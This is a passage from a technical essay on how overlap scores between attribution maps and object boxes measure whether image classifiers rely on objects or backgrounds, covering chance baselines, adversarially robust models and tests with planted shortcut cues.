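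Recall locality also leaves out every pixel outside the box, so it cannot show whether attribution is concentrated inside the box. Of the three locality scores, only precision compares the two areas. F1 combines this comparison with the balance of positive and negative attribution, so it cannot show whether trained classifiers scored higher than the random network with BIG because their attribution was better placed or because more of it was positive.

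### Guesses that ignore the model

Researchers who use attribution maps to locate objects have long had to ask how well they could do without a map. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested several attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They drew a box around the high-scoring part of each map and counted the box as an error if its IoU with the human-drawn box was below 0.5.

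Taking the whole image as the box gave an error of 38.56%, although the paper's table lists it as 39.7%. Both figures are lower than the 41.9% error of one of the real methods, which slides a grey patch across the photograph and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. The best method, which fills in parts of the photograph with realistic background, had an error of 24.03%. That is about 76% correct, but only about 15 percentage points better than taking the whole image, which doesn't use a classifier.

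The IoU between the whole image and a box is a, the fraction of the image that the box covers, so guessing the whole image succeeds when the box covers at least half of it. About 60% of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs must have had boxes that large, which makes an average of 49% in Wang's sample less surprising.

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a better guess favours the centre. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, introduced a baseline that uses the same map for every photograph, a round blob brightest at the centre and fading outward. They compared it with methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. The oldest of these is class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

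*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, reports the results below, averaged over three network architectures. The ImageNet score is the percentage of photographs in which a box drawn from the map matches the human-drawn box, averaged over lenient, medium and strict IoU cutoffs. The other two scores use masks and measure how well the map ranks the object's pixels above the rest.

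| Dataset | Centre blob | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| CUB, photographs of birds | 55.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenImages, everyday photographs | 46.7 | 60.5 |

The blob gets more than three quarters of CAM's score on all three datasets. The birds' locations are especially easy to guess because birds are usually in the middle of the picture. In the original study, Choe and colleagues trained the methods on the bird photographs with randomly chosen settings, and 66% of the resulting models located birds less accurately than the blob did.

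CAM's lead over the blob may also be overstated. Choe and colleagues tried 30 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one that located objects best on a separate set of photographs with known object positions, whereas the blob has no training settings to tune. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) show in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that using human-drawn boxes to choose models and thresholds inflates localisation scores. Localisation accuracy fell considerably when they chose models by classification accuracy and set thresholds automatically. The same problem would arise if a researcher tried several degrees of blurring, kept the one with the highest overlap, and reported the result as a finding about the classifier.

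Choe and colleagues also tested gradient-based maps on OpenImages, after blurring them heavily. The plain gradient scored 54.8 and Integrated Gradients 57.5, both well above the blob's 46.7. This is some evidence that the gradients of ordinary classifiers do contain information about where the object is. That information may be hard to detect in unblurred maps, where neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs. SmoothGrad, which had the highest precision in Wang and colleagues' comparison, scored only 44.4, less than the blob. The two studies used different datasets, processing and scores, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do show that a method's rank on one score is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

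A map can score higher than the blob without reflecting the classifier. Guided Backpropagation, which traces edges regardless of what the network has learned, scored 54.2 on the same test, almost as high as the plain gradient.

### Controls

The easiest control is to subtract a, the fraction of the image inside the box, from each photograph's precision and average the differences, so that chance performance scores 0. This requires no extra runs of the classifier, since the researcher already has the boxes. Dividing by a, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do, puts chance at 1 but gives small boxes far more influence. Suppose one box covers 2% of the image and has a precision of 0.10, while another covers 60% and has a precision of 0.90. The ratios are 5 and 1.5, but the differences are 0.08 and 0.30. A researcher who reports only one of these scores should say which, because the two can rank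 the same classifiers differently.

Subtracting a corrects for the size of the box but not for its position. A map that always highlights the centre would still score above zero. To correct for this, a researcher can score each map a second time using boxes taken from other photographs, scaled to the same image size. These boxes have the same range of sizes and the same tendency to be near the centre, but they have no particular connection to the photograph. Let P(i, k) be the precision of photograph i's map with photograph k's box. The corrected score is

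average of P(i, i) − average of P(i, k) over all pairs with i ≠ k

This is exactly zero for the centre blob, because its map is the same for every photograph and so each box contributes the same precision to both averages. A positive result means the maps follow the objects from one photograph to the next.

Guided Backpropagation would also pass this control, because the edges it traces move with the object. Another control is to compute the corrected score for a network with random weights. If the two networks score the same, the trained network's score comes from the photographs and the attribution method rather than from anything the network has learned.

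Wang used a random ResNet-50 as the reference for every architecture, including VGG16 and two vision transformers. It would be better to randomise each architecture separately, several times, because the architecture itself can shape the map. When a convolutional layer moves a 3 by 3 filter one pixel at a time, the filter covers a pixel in the middle of the image nine times but a corner pixel only four times, even with padding around the edge. This alone could shift some attribution away from the borders, where there is usually no object. A vision transformer has no such layer between its patches, so its untrained maps may look quite different.

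Results should also be split by box size, because an average over all photographs can hide a classifier that finds large objects but relies on the background when the object is small. Precision can exceed chance by up to 0.90 when the box covers 10% of the image, but by at most 0.25 when it covers 75%, so with a large box even a classifier that relies entirely on the object looks only slightly better than noise. A plot of precision against a, the fraction of the image inside the box, shows this because maps with no information about position lie along the diagonal on average.

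Box size can make two classifiers score differently even when neither map carries any information. Wang and colleagues used only correctly classified photographs, so the selection can differ between classifiers. Suppose boxes cover 60% of the image in half of the photographs and 20% in the other half. A classifier that labels all of them correctly has a precision at chance of 0.40. A less accurate classifier that gets all of the large objects right but only half of the small ones has a precision at chance of 0.47. The less accurate classifier then appears to rely more on the object, but only because it failed on some of the photographs with small boxes. Scoring both classifiers on the same photographs prevents this.

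## Scores of accurate models and of adversarially robust models

When researchers score several classifiers on the same photographs, the overlap scores do not clearly rise with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they are higher for classifiers trained to resist adversarial noise.

### Accuracy and overlap with boxes

Wang compared five standard models whose accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 58.1% to 81.1%: SqueezeNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B32 and ViT-B16. With each of the three attribution methods, the five models had nearly the same average F1 locality on 1,000 ImageNette photographs. Wang concludes that even the most accurate classifiers may rely on features they should not use.

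Five classifiers are too few to rule out a trend. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The accuracies also cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the locality scores cover only ten. With two of the three methods, the trained classifiers scored about the same as a network with random weights, so those methods are unlikely to detect smaller differences between trained classifiers.

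Bang and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 195 ImageNet classifiers, which have between 1 and 200 million parameters and accuracies that span more than 25 percentage points. They compared each model's plain-gradient maps with the bounding boxes in the ImageNet validation set, and also used Grad-CAM for the 150 models with convolutional layers. Some accurate models had low scores, and some inaccurate models had high ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate model can score well by relying on a poor cue inside the box, such as the redness of an apple.

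The IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores from different attribution methods. The plain-gradient scores are also hard to interpret by themselves. A pixel counted as important if its value was more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the values were normally distributed, about 16% of pixels would qualify. If those pixels were scattered at random and the box covered 35.8% of the photograph, the IoU would be about 0.12, which is within the range observed with the plain gradient.

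IoU and the pointing game ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Part of this agreement may come from differences between types of model, because transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. If the 45 models without convolutional layers had the lowest scores on both measures and the order was otherwise random, the rank correlation would be 0.53.

A transformer works on patches, so its plain-gradient map often consists of rectangular blocks, whereas the map of a convolutional network varies more smoothly. Bang and colleagues therefore conclude that the scores of the two types are not directly comparable, and they do not take the transformers' low scores as a sign of worse features. Wang's five models include both types, which is another reason to doubt that the models' similar scores mean similar feature alignment.

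Bang and colleagues also tested whether overlap predicts how well a model handles new images. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's second-to-last layer, using one labelled example for each CIFAR-100 class. They expected models with higher overlap to do better, but found no correlation. They suggest that overlap may not predict generalisation, or that CIFAR-100's tiny pictures, which usually show a single object, may not require a model to pick the object out. The test also used new classes, whereas Wang's concern is familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, so a model that relies on couches to recognise cats could still do well on the test.

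### Accuracy and human importance maps

Fel and colleagues compared 84 ImageNet classifiers with human importance maps from the ClickMe game and found that more accurate models scored lower. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the model's plain-gradient map and the human map. They then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

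DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest score, 38%. More accurate models scored lower. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which is 63% accurate. A comparison with Clicktionary, the game with two human players, showed a similar decline.

These percentages correspond to low correlations, about 0.25 for DenseNet121 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre and contains no information about the individual photograph. Only 42 of the 84 models did better than this average map.

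The decline could mean that newer models use features that people do not, or that their gradients are harder to interpret. ConvNeXt, for instance, first divides the photograph into 4-by-4-pixel patches, which may make its gradients blocky. A blocky map correlates poorly with a smooth human one even if both highlight the same part of the object.

Another experiment by Fel and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because it needs no attribution maps. They showed 199 participants photographs that revealed between 1% and 100% of the regions marked by Clicktionary players, against a background of noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and answer whether it contained an animal. The models classified the same pictures, and Fel and colleagues compared how the performance of people and models rose as more of the object appeared. Again, the more accurate models tended to match people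 less well, and BagNet33 matched them best.

Some of the decline therefore seems to be in the models' behaviour and not just in their gradients. However, the experiment also measures how well each model handles unfamiliar images, because partly hidden objects surrounded by noise look very different from the photographs the models were trained on. Fel and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the newest models have become better than people at ImageNet, or because they exploit shortcuts in the dataset. They consider shortcuts at least as likely an explanation, since many of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

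They also found that a network can become more accurate while agreeing more with people. They trained four networks with an extra objective that rewarded similarity between the plain-gradient map and the ClickMe map. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. The retrained transformer also matched people better on the partly hidden pictures, which the training had not rewarded, so its behaviour probably changed as well as its map. However, Dembinsky and colleagues found with pictures of clothing that such training can change a map much more than the classifier's behaviour.

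### Accuracy and changes of background

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much 326 ImageNet classifiers rely on the background. They replaced the backgrounds of photographs with backgrounds from other classes and recorded how much accuracy fell. They call the resulting score "object focus", and a value of 1 means that accuracy did not fall.

Object focus rose with accuracy. EVA02-B/14, which labels 88% of ImageNet photographs correctly, had an object focus of 0.97, while the groups of models compared had averages between 0.88 and 0.95. More accurate models therefore seem to depend less on the background. This trend does not appear in the box scores of Wang or Bang and colleagues.

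This result is compatible with the decline that Fel and colleagues found, because a model can depend less on the background and still use parts of the object that people do not mark. It conflicts more directly with Wang's flat scores, since both concern the object and its surroundings. Changing the background gives stronger evidence on that question because it shows how the background affects the classifier's output. But the altered photographs look artificial, and models with higher object focus also performed better on images with blur and other corruptions, so some of the trend may reflect a general tolerance of unusual images.

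Hesse and colleagues also found a case in which attention maps do not match a model's behaviour. Self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels, were known for attention maps that closely follow the outlines of objects. Yet when only their final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, self-supervised models had a lower object focus than comparable supervised ones, 0.88 against 0.93. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that attention maps may not be reliable explanations. When the whole network was then trained on the labels, object focus was 0.95, slightly above that of the supervised models.

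### Robustness and overlap

A classifier F is ε-locally robust at a photograph x if small changes cannot alter its label:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

The number p determines how to measure the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few values a lot or many values a little.

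Adversarial training aims for this property. For each training photograph, an attack searches within the limit for the change that most increases the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does. The classifier then learns from the altered photograph. Wang expected this to improve feature alignment because people are robust in this sense. Noise too faint to see does not make a person mistake a cat for a dog, so it should not fool a classifier that uses the same features.

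Wang tested adversarially robust versions of four of the five models, as he could not find a robust SqueezeNet. The four had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255, meaning that an attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under a strong attack, they still labelled between 25.9% (VGG16) and 43.0% (ViT-B16) of photographs correctly, whereas the accuracy of the standard versions fell almost to zero.

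Every robust model had a higher F1 locality than every standard model, with all three attribution methods. Among the robust models, F1 rose with accuracy under attack when Wang used Integrated Gradients or Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), but it hardly rose with the plain gradient. This second trend is based on four models with different architectures. The two transformers were also the two most robust models, so the trend could equally reflect a difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

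Wang and colleagues published more detailed figures for ResNet-50 in 2021. The robust version was trained against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 3.0, which is about two brightness steps per value when spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size. In the table, "boundary gradient" is the plain gradient at the nearest input they could find with a different label. The F1 scores are calculated from the averages of precision and recall.

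| Map | Precision: standard → robust | Recall: standard → robust | F1: standard → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| Boundary gradient | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.82 |

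Precision rose with every method, and most of the robust model's scores are well above the estimated chance level of 0.49. Larger boxes probably don't explain the rise. Wang and colleagues kept only correctly classified photographs, so the robust model's sample could have contained more large objects. But if the average box had grown from 49% to 60% of the image, the plain gradient's chance-level IoU would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.38, and the measured IoU stayed at 0.33.

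This IoU ignores the size of attributions, so the constant score also suggests that the positive pixels are spread about as widely in the robust model as in the standard one. Precision rose because the largest values moved into the box.

Wang explains the plain gradient's small gain in F1 by saying that people are insensitive to tiny changes in single pixels. The table suggests that recall is a simpler explanation. Precision rose almost as much with the plain gradient (0.13) as with Integrated Gradients (0.15), but the plain gradient's recall stayed at 0.50 because half of the attribution inside the box is still negative. At that recall, F1 cannot exceed 0.67 even if all the positive attribution falls inside the box.

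### Different features or clearer gradients

The higher scores could mean that robust models use different features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard models use many patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by an imperceptible change to the image. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, so the model has to use others, which are more likely to be visible to people. On this account, the robust model's maps look better because the model is better aligned. Wang accepts this account and concludes that standard models' poor maps are evidence of misalignment.

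It is also possible that the two kinds of model use similar features and that only the gradients differ. The gradients of robust models tend to resemble the object, a property that researchers call perceptual alignment. Adversarial training acts on gradients directly. For a small ℓ2 limit ε, the loss after the worst allowed change is approximately

loss(x) + ε · ‖∇loss(x)‖₂

The second term grows with the length of the gradient. Nonzero gradient values on a patch of empty sky increase this term but do little to help the classifier find the right label, so training tends to shrink them. The map can therefore become cleaner even if the sky had hardly affected the classifier's answers to real photographs.

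Wang and colleagues give a geometric version of the second explanation. They argue that a map is useful if it gives the direction perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance from the photograph, and the nearest boundary is at distance r, then the gradient at the photograph differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λ · r. Robust models have smoother boundaries and so a smaller λ, which makes their plain gradients a better guide to the boundary.

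To test this, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the plain gradient and the boundary gradient on ImageNet. The average was 8.48 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for the robust one. This distance depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. For example, two gradients at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart if each has length 10, but 1 apart if each has length 1. Some of the measured distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1, so Wang and colleagues did not scale the gradients to length 1. Adversarial training shortens gradients, so at least part of the drop may be unrelated to smoother boundaries.

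The correlation of 0.46 described earlier, between the plain gradient's precision and its closeness to the boundary gradient, comes from the standard ResNet-50 alone. The corresponding correlation for Integrated Gradients and BIG was 0.30. Since the classifier is the same, this is some evidence that overlap depends on how readable the gradient is. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in precision, and object size could produce some of the correlation. A large box raises precision by itself, and if the classifier has shorter gradients on photographs of large objects, the two gradients will also be closer together there.

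Measuring both models at the boundary does not close the gap between them, as it should if the plain gradient's distance from the boundary were the whole problem. The boundary gradient has the same precision as the plain gradient, 0.47 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, and with BIG the gap widens from 0.13 to 0.20. This counts against the geometric explanation, but a standard model's gradients may still be noisy everywhere, including at the boundary. BIG is also less reliable on the standard model, because the attacks that find its baseline failed more often there.

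### Tests of whether gradients mark the informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels of every picture by the absolute value of the gradient. They then trained one new network on pictures that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on pictures that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in test accuracy:

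DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means that the large gradients mark the more informative pixels. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%. The pixels that the gradient ranked lowest were therefore better for recognising the object than those it ranked highest. DiffROAR was positive for robust ResNets and increased with stronger adversarial training. The gradients of simpler standard networks marked informative pixels in photographs of house numbers, but were often no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

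The results also held for the gradient of the loss, so a function added equally to all logits cannot explain them. A weakness of DiffROAR is that it measures what a new network can learn from the selected pixels, not what the original network used. The new network might even learn from the shape of the selection. If a robust model's largest gradients trace the outline of a dog, the new network can learn the label from that outline, whatever the values of the pixels along it.

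Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant pixels are known. Each picture consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers, so both relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. With a box around the digit, the robust networks would have scored far higher even though both kinds of network relied on it. A poor map therefore doesn't always mean that a network relies on misaligned features, which contradicts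 Wang's inference as a general rule.

Shah and colleagues attribute the extra highlighting to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one picture also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting where each input has d blocks and the signal appears in one of the first d/2. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on all d/2 blocks where the signal might be and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, a box around the actual signal would contain a fifth of the gradient's total magnitude.

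Leakage is a plausible reason why standard models score close to chance on photographs, since a cat can appear almost anywhere in the frame. The gradient is still correct in a sense, because adding a second digit to the empty block could well change the network's output, as it could change a person's answer. But this sensitivity is not evidence that the network used the empty block to classify the original picture.

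BlockMNIST shows that clearer gradients can raise an overlap score even when the network still relies on the same region. It does not rule out that robust ImageNet models also use different features, because real photographs contain backgrounds that help predict the label and BlockMNIST deliberately has none.

### Robust models and real backgrounds

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared how much classifiers depend on objects and on backgrounds in photographs. They collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with a mask around every object. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and recorded the accuracy in each case. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their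 average, the relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest accuracy gap possible for a given average accuracy, which makes comparisons fairer between models that tolerate noise well and models that do not. For example, accuracies of 60% and 40% give an RFS of 0.2, while 95% and 85% give 0.5, because a model that is 90% accurate on average has less room for a gap.

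Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups, much lower than that of standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues painted the background grey. Neither the strength of the adversarial training nor adjusting the noise for the size of each region affected the result much.

The same study measured the IoU between Grad-CAM maps and the object masks. Average overlap was similar across models despite the large differences in RFS, and it was high for robust ResNets. Among vision transformers, DeiTs tended to have higher overlap than ViTs but a much lower RFS. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may not fully show what a model is sensitive to. Overlap differed more between classes than between models, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons based on the ten classes of ImageNette.

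A classifier can have a low RFS without using the background as a clue. If it relies on an object's outline, it needs the contrast between the object and its surroundings, and noise on either side of the edge disrupts that contrast. Its RFS would then be close to zero, even though people use outlines too. This may apply to robust models, because Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture from 0.29 to 0.72.

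A second study by members of the same group, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), deals with this objection. It tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half of them trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto new backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The pasted objects have similar edges in both sets, so a difference in accuracy is probably due to the background's connection with the label.

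This difference was larger in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models than in the standard models. For the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, putting a bird on the wrong background harmed all of the ℓ2 models and 60% of the ℓ∞ models more than it harmed the standard model.

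Tests on photographs without any pasting gave similar evidence. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects at home, in unusual positions and surroundings. The robust models lost more accuracy on these than their lower accuracy on ImageNet would predict. They did not show this extra loss on photographs with added blur or noise, which keep the usual surroundings.

A linear model shows why adversarial training can have this effect. Let the model predict Y from the features X with weights θ. An attacker who can change the features by at most ε in the ℓp norm can raise the error to

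|Y − θ · X| + ε · ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Suppose one feature represents the cat and another the couch, and the two nearly always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the cat and 0 on the couch predicts about as well as a weight of 0.5 on each. Against an ℓ2 attack, q is 2, and the relevant norm is 1 for the first choice but √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 for the second, so using the couch as well makes the attack less damaging. Against an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1, and the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. The couch then helps only if its feature varies on a larger scale than the cat's, so a smaller weight is enough. This matches the stronger and more consistent effect in the ℓ2 models, although deep networks are not linear.

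The difference is smaller across a wider range of models. Hesse and colleagues found an average object focus of 0.93 for adversarially trained models and 0.94 for matching standard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adversarial training therefore does not always increase reliance on the background, but this comparison gives no evidence that it reduces it.

### How overlap and background reliance can both rise

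The 2021 comparison and the RIVAL10 study both used a robust ResNet-50 from the same public collection, with the same ℓ2 limit of 3.0, so the two are very likely the same network, apart from a new final layer for the ten RIVAL10 classes. Its gradients fall inside the box more than those of a standard ResNet-50, and robust ResNets as a group are more sensitive than standard ones to the background relative to the object.

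Both findings can be true because they concern changes of different sizes. A plain gradient describes the effect of changes too small to see, whereas heavy noise or a new background alters thousands of pixels greatly. Integrated Gradients and BIG cover larger changes, but each follows only one line per photograph, and neither line leads to an image of the same object in a different scene.

Noise in the maps can also hide an increase in reliance on the background. Suppose that a standard model's reliance is 90% on the object and 10% on the background, but that only 20% of its attribution reflects this and the other 80% is spread evenly over the image. If the box covers half of the image, precision is

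0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Now suppose that a robust model's reliance is 80% on the object and 20% on the background, and that 70% of its attribution reflects this. Its precision is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

The robust model scores higher although it relies twice as much on the background. The numbers are invented, but BlockMNIST shows that the maps of standard and robust networks can differ this much in clarity. The background tests suggest that reliance on the background can increase at the same time.

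The higher scores of robust models are therefore weak evidence that these models rely less on the background. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the direct tests mostly suggest that they rely on it more. Wang's four robust models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the background tests gave mixed results for models trained that way. Testing those four models and their standard versions on new backgrounds would show whether the rise in locality came with any change in what the models rely on.

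## Tests on models whose behaviour is known

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary ImageNet classifier relies on, so nobody can tell whether its overlap score is right. Researchers therefore alter the training pictures so that something irrelevant, such as a coloured square in the corner, predicts the label. They train one classifier on these pictures and another on pictures in which the square is unrelated to the label. A useful score should be much lower for the first classifier than for the second.

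A classifier may not use a cue that was planted for it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a classifier that learned to tell two pictures apart, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. Either shape was enough to distinguish them. When the shapes appeared in separate pictures, the classifier was right every time about the edge shapes but only half the time about the centre shapes, no better than guessing. A researcher who assumed it used the centre shape would have graded an accurate map as wrong. These experiments therefore need to check which cue the classifier uses without relying on a map, usually by measuring its accuracy on pictures where the cue is missing or scrambled.

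### A coloured square and a hair colour

Bang and colleagues added a 5 by 5 pixel square to the top left corner of each MNIST image. In one version of the dataset, the square's colour depended on the digit, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 had an orange one. In the other version, the colours were random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version.

The shortcut model, which had learned from the informative colours, labelled 99.6% of test pictures correctly when the colours matched the digits and 46.1% when the colours were random. The control model got 98.1% in both cases. Bang and colleagues computed plain-gradient maps and played the pointing game, using the digit's pixels in place of a box. The top pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the control model and 4.8% for the shortcut model. When they used the square as the region instead, the top pixel was inside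 it in 93.7% of pictures for the shortcut model and in none for the control model. The square covers 3.2% of the picture, so chance cannot explain the shortcut model's score.

The score clearly identifies the shortcut model, but it is a poor measure of how much the model relies on each cue. A network that used only the colour would get about 10% of the random-colour pictures right. The shortcut model got 46.1%, so it followed the digit in about 40% of the pictures where digit and colour disagreed. Yet its top pixel was in the square nearly every time. The pointing game counts only the strongest response, so a second cue can influence many answers while hardly affecting the score.

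The control model's top-scoring pixel was on the black background in about 30% of pictures, although the digit was the only information the model had. The map may still be right, because a little extra ink in the gaps of a 3 would turn it into an 8, so the model has to respond to empty pixels too.

In their second experiment, Bang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces in which smiles are more common on black-haired people than on blond ones. They exaggerated this bias to 100 to 1 in the training pictures and 10 to 1 in the test pictures, and trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles. The biased model was right on 93.6% of these test pictures, compared with 91.8% for an unbiased model trained on equal numbers of each combination of hair colour and expression. On a balanced test set, the biased model's accuracy fell to 66.2%, and on the two rare combinations it was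 15% and 47%.

The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was never on the mouth for the biased model, but was there in 26.3% of pictures for the unbiased model. The unbiased model scored higher, as it should, but 26.3% is low for a model that works well, and a developer who had only that model might have rejected it. Bang and colleagues point out that the unbiased model's maps also covered the cheeks and eyes, which people also use to recognise a smile.

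Bang and colleagues trained all three of the equally accurate smile classifiers described earlier on the balanced pictures, then compared their Grad-CAM maps with five regions of the face. The table shows how often a map's highest point fell in each region. The regions overlap because "skin" covers most of the face.

| Classifier | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
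| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Classifier B scores 0.2% on the mouth, almost the same as the biased model's 0%. But B learned from pictures in which hair colour did not predict smiling, and it was 92% accurate. A score based on the mouth alone therefore cannot distinguish a sound classifier from one that relies on hair colour.

Bang and colleagues suggest that the region could include the whole face. All three classifiers would then score well, but the biased model might too, because some of its maps highlighted the eyebrows, which are inside the face and often match the hair. Scoring against several regions, as in the table, avoids choosing a single correct one, and a high share on the hair would be a clear warning. But the developer would have to suspect the hair beforehand, and Bang and colleagues say an advantage of their method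 is that nobody needs to guess the shortcut in advance.

### Cues that the maps missed

A coloured square is about the easiest cue to find, since it is bright and appears in the same corner of every picture. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tried cues that are harder to find in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. Then they chose one of the two labels and altered every picture that had it, by blurring part of the picture, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Because the species no longer predicts the label, a classifier with high accuracy must be using the alteration.

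Of 100 classifiers trained this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the attribution, ignoring its sign, fell in the altered region. This share should be close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods achieved that consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributes in combination with the others. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put an average of 69% of the attribution there. An uninformative map would score 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

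The maps often missed a cue when it was the absence of something. If only the pictures with one label have a watermark, a classifier can recognise the other label by the empty corner, but the maps marked a watermark more reliably than an empty corner. None of the methods dependably detected faint alterations, though maps would be most useful for these because people can find an obvious watermark without help.

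Real classifiers usually combine cues, so Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the bird still carried some information. Suppose the label matches the bird in 80% of pictures and the watermark in all of them. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit, averages what a cue adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it comes first and from 80% to 100% if it comes second, an average of 35 points. The bird raises accuracy from 50% to 80% if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, an average of 15 points. The watermark should get 35/50, or 70%, of the credit, and more if the classifier makes less use of the bird. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell as expected when the bird became more informative. With the other alterations, SHAP showed no such trend, although it is meant to approximate Shapley values.

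In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a spurious cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that lacked it and required the classifier's answer to switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. The attribution maps showed the tag and the stripes, but all four methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did poorly at showing the blur. This is a serious problem for overlap scores, because a blurred background lies outside the object's box, where these scores are supposed to help reveal a shortcut.

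A better map would not solve the problem for every cue. One of the shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues planted was a colour cast over the whole picture. If a classifier relied on the cast, an accurate map could spread the attribution evenly over the entire picture. The share of attribution inside the box would then equal the box's share of the picture's area, which is the chance level.

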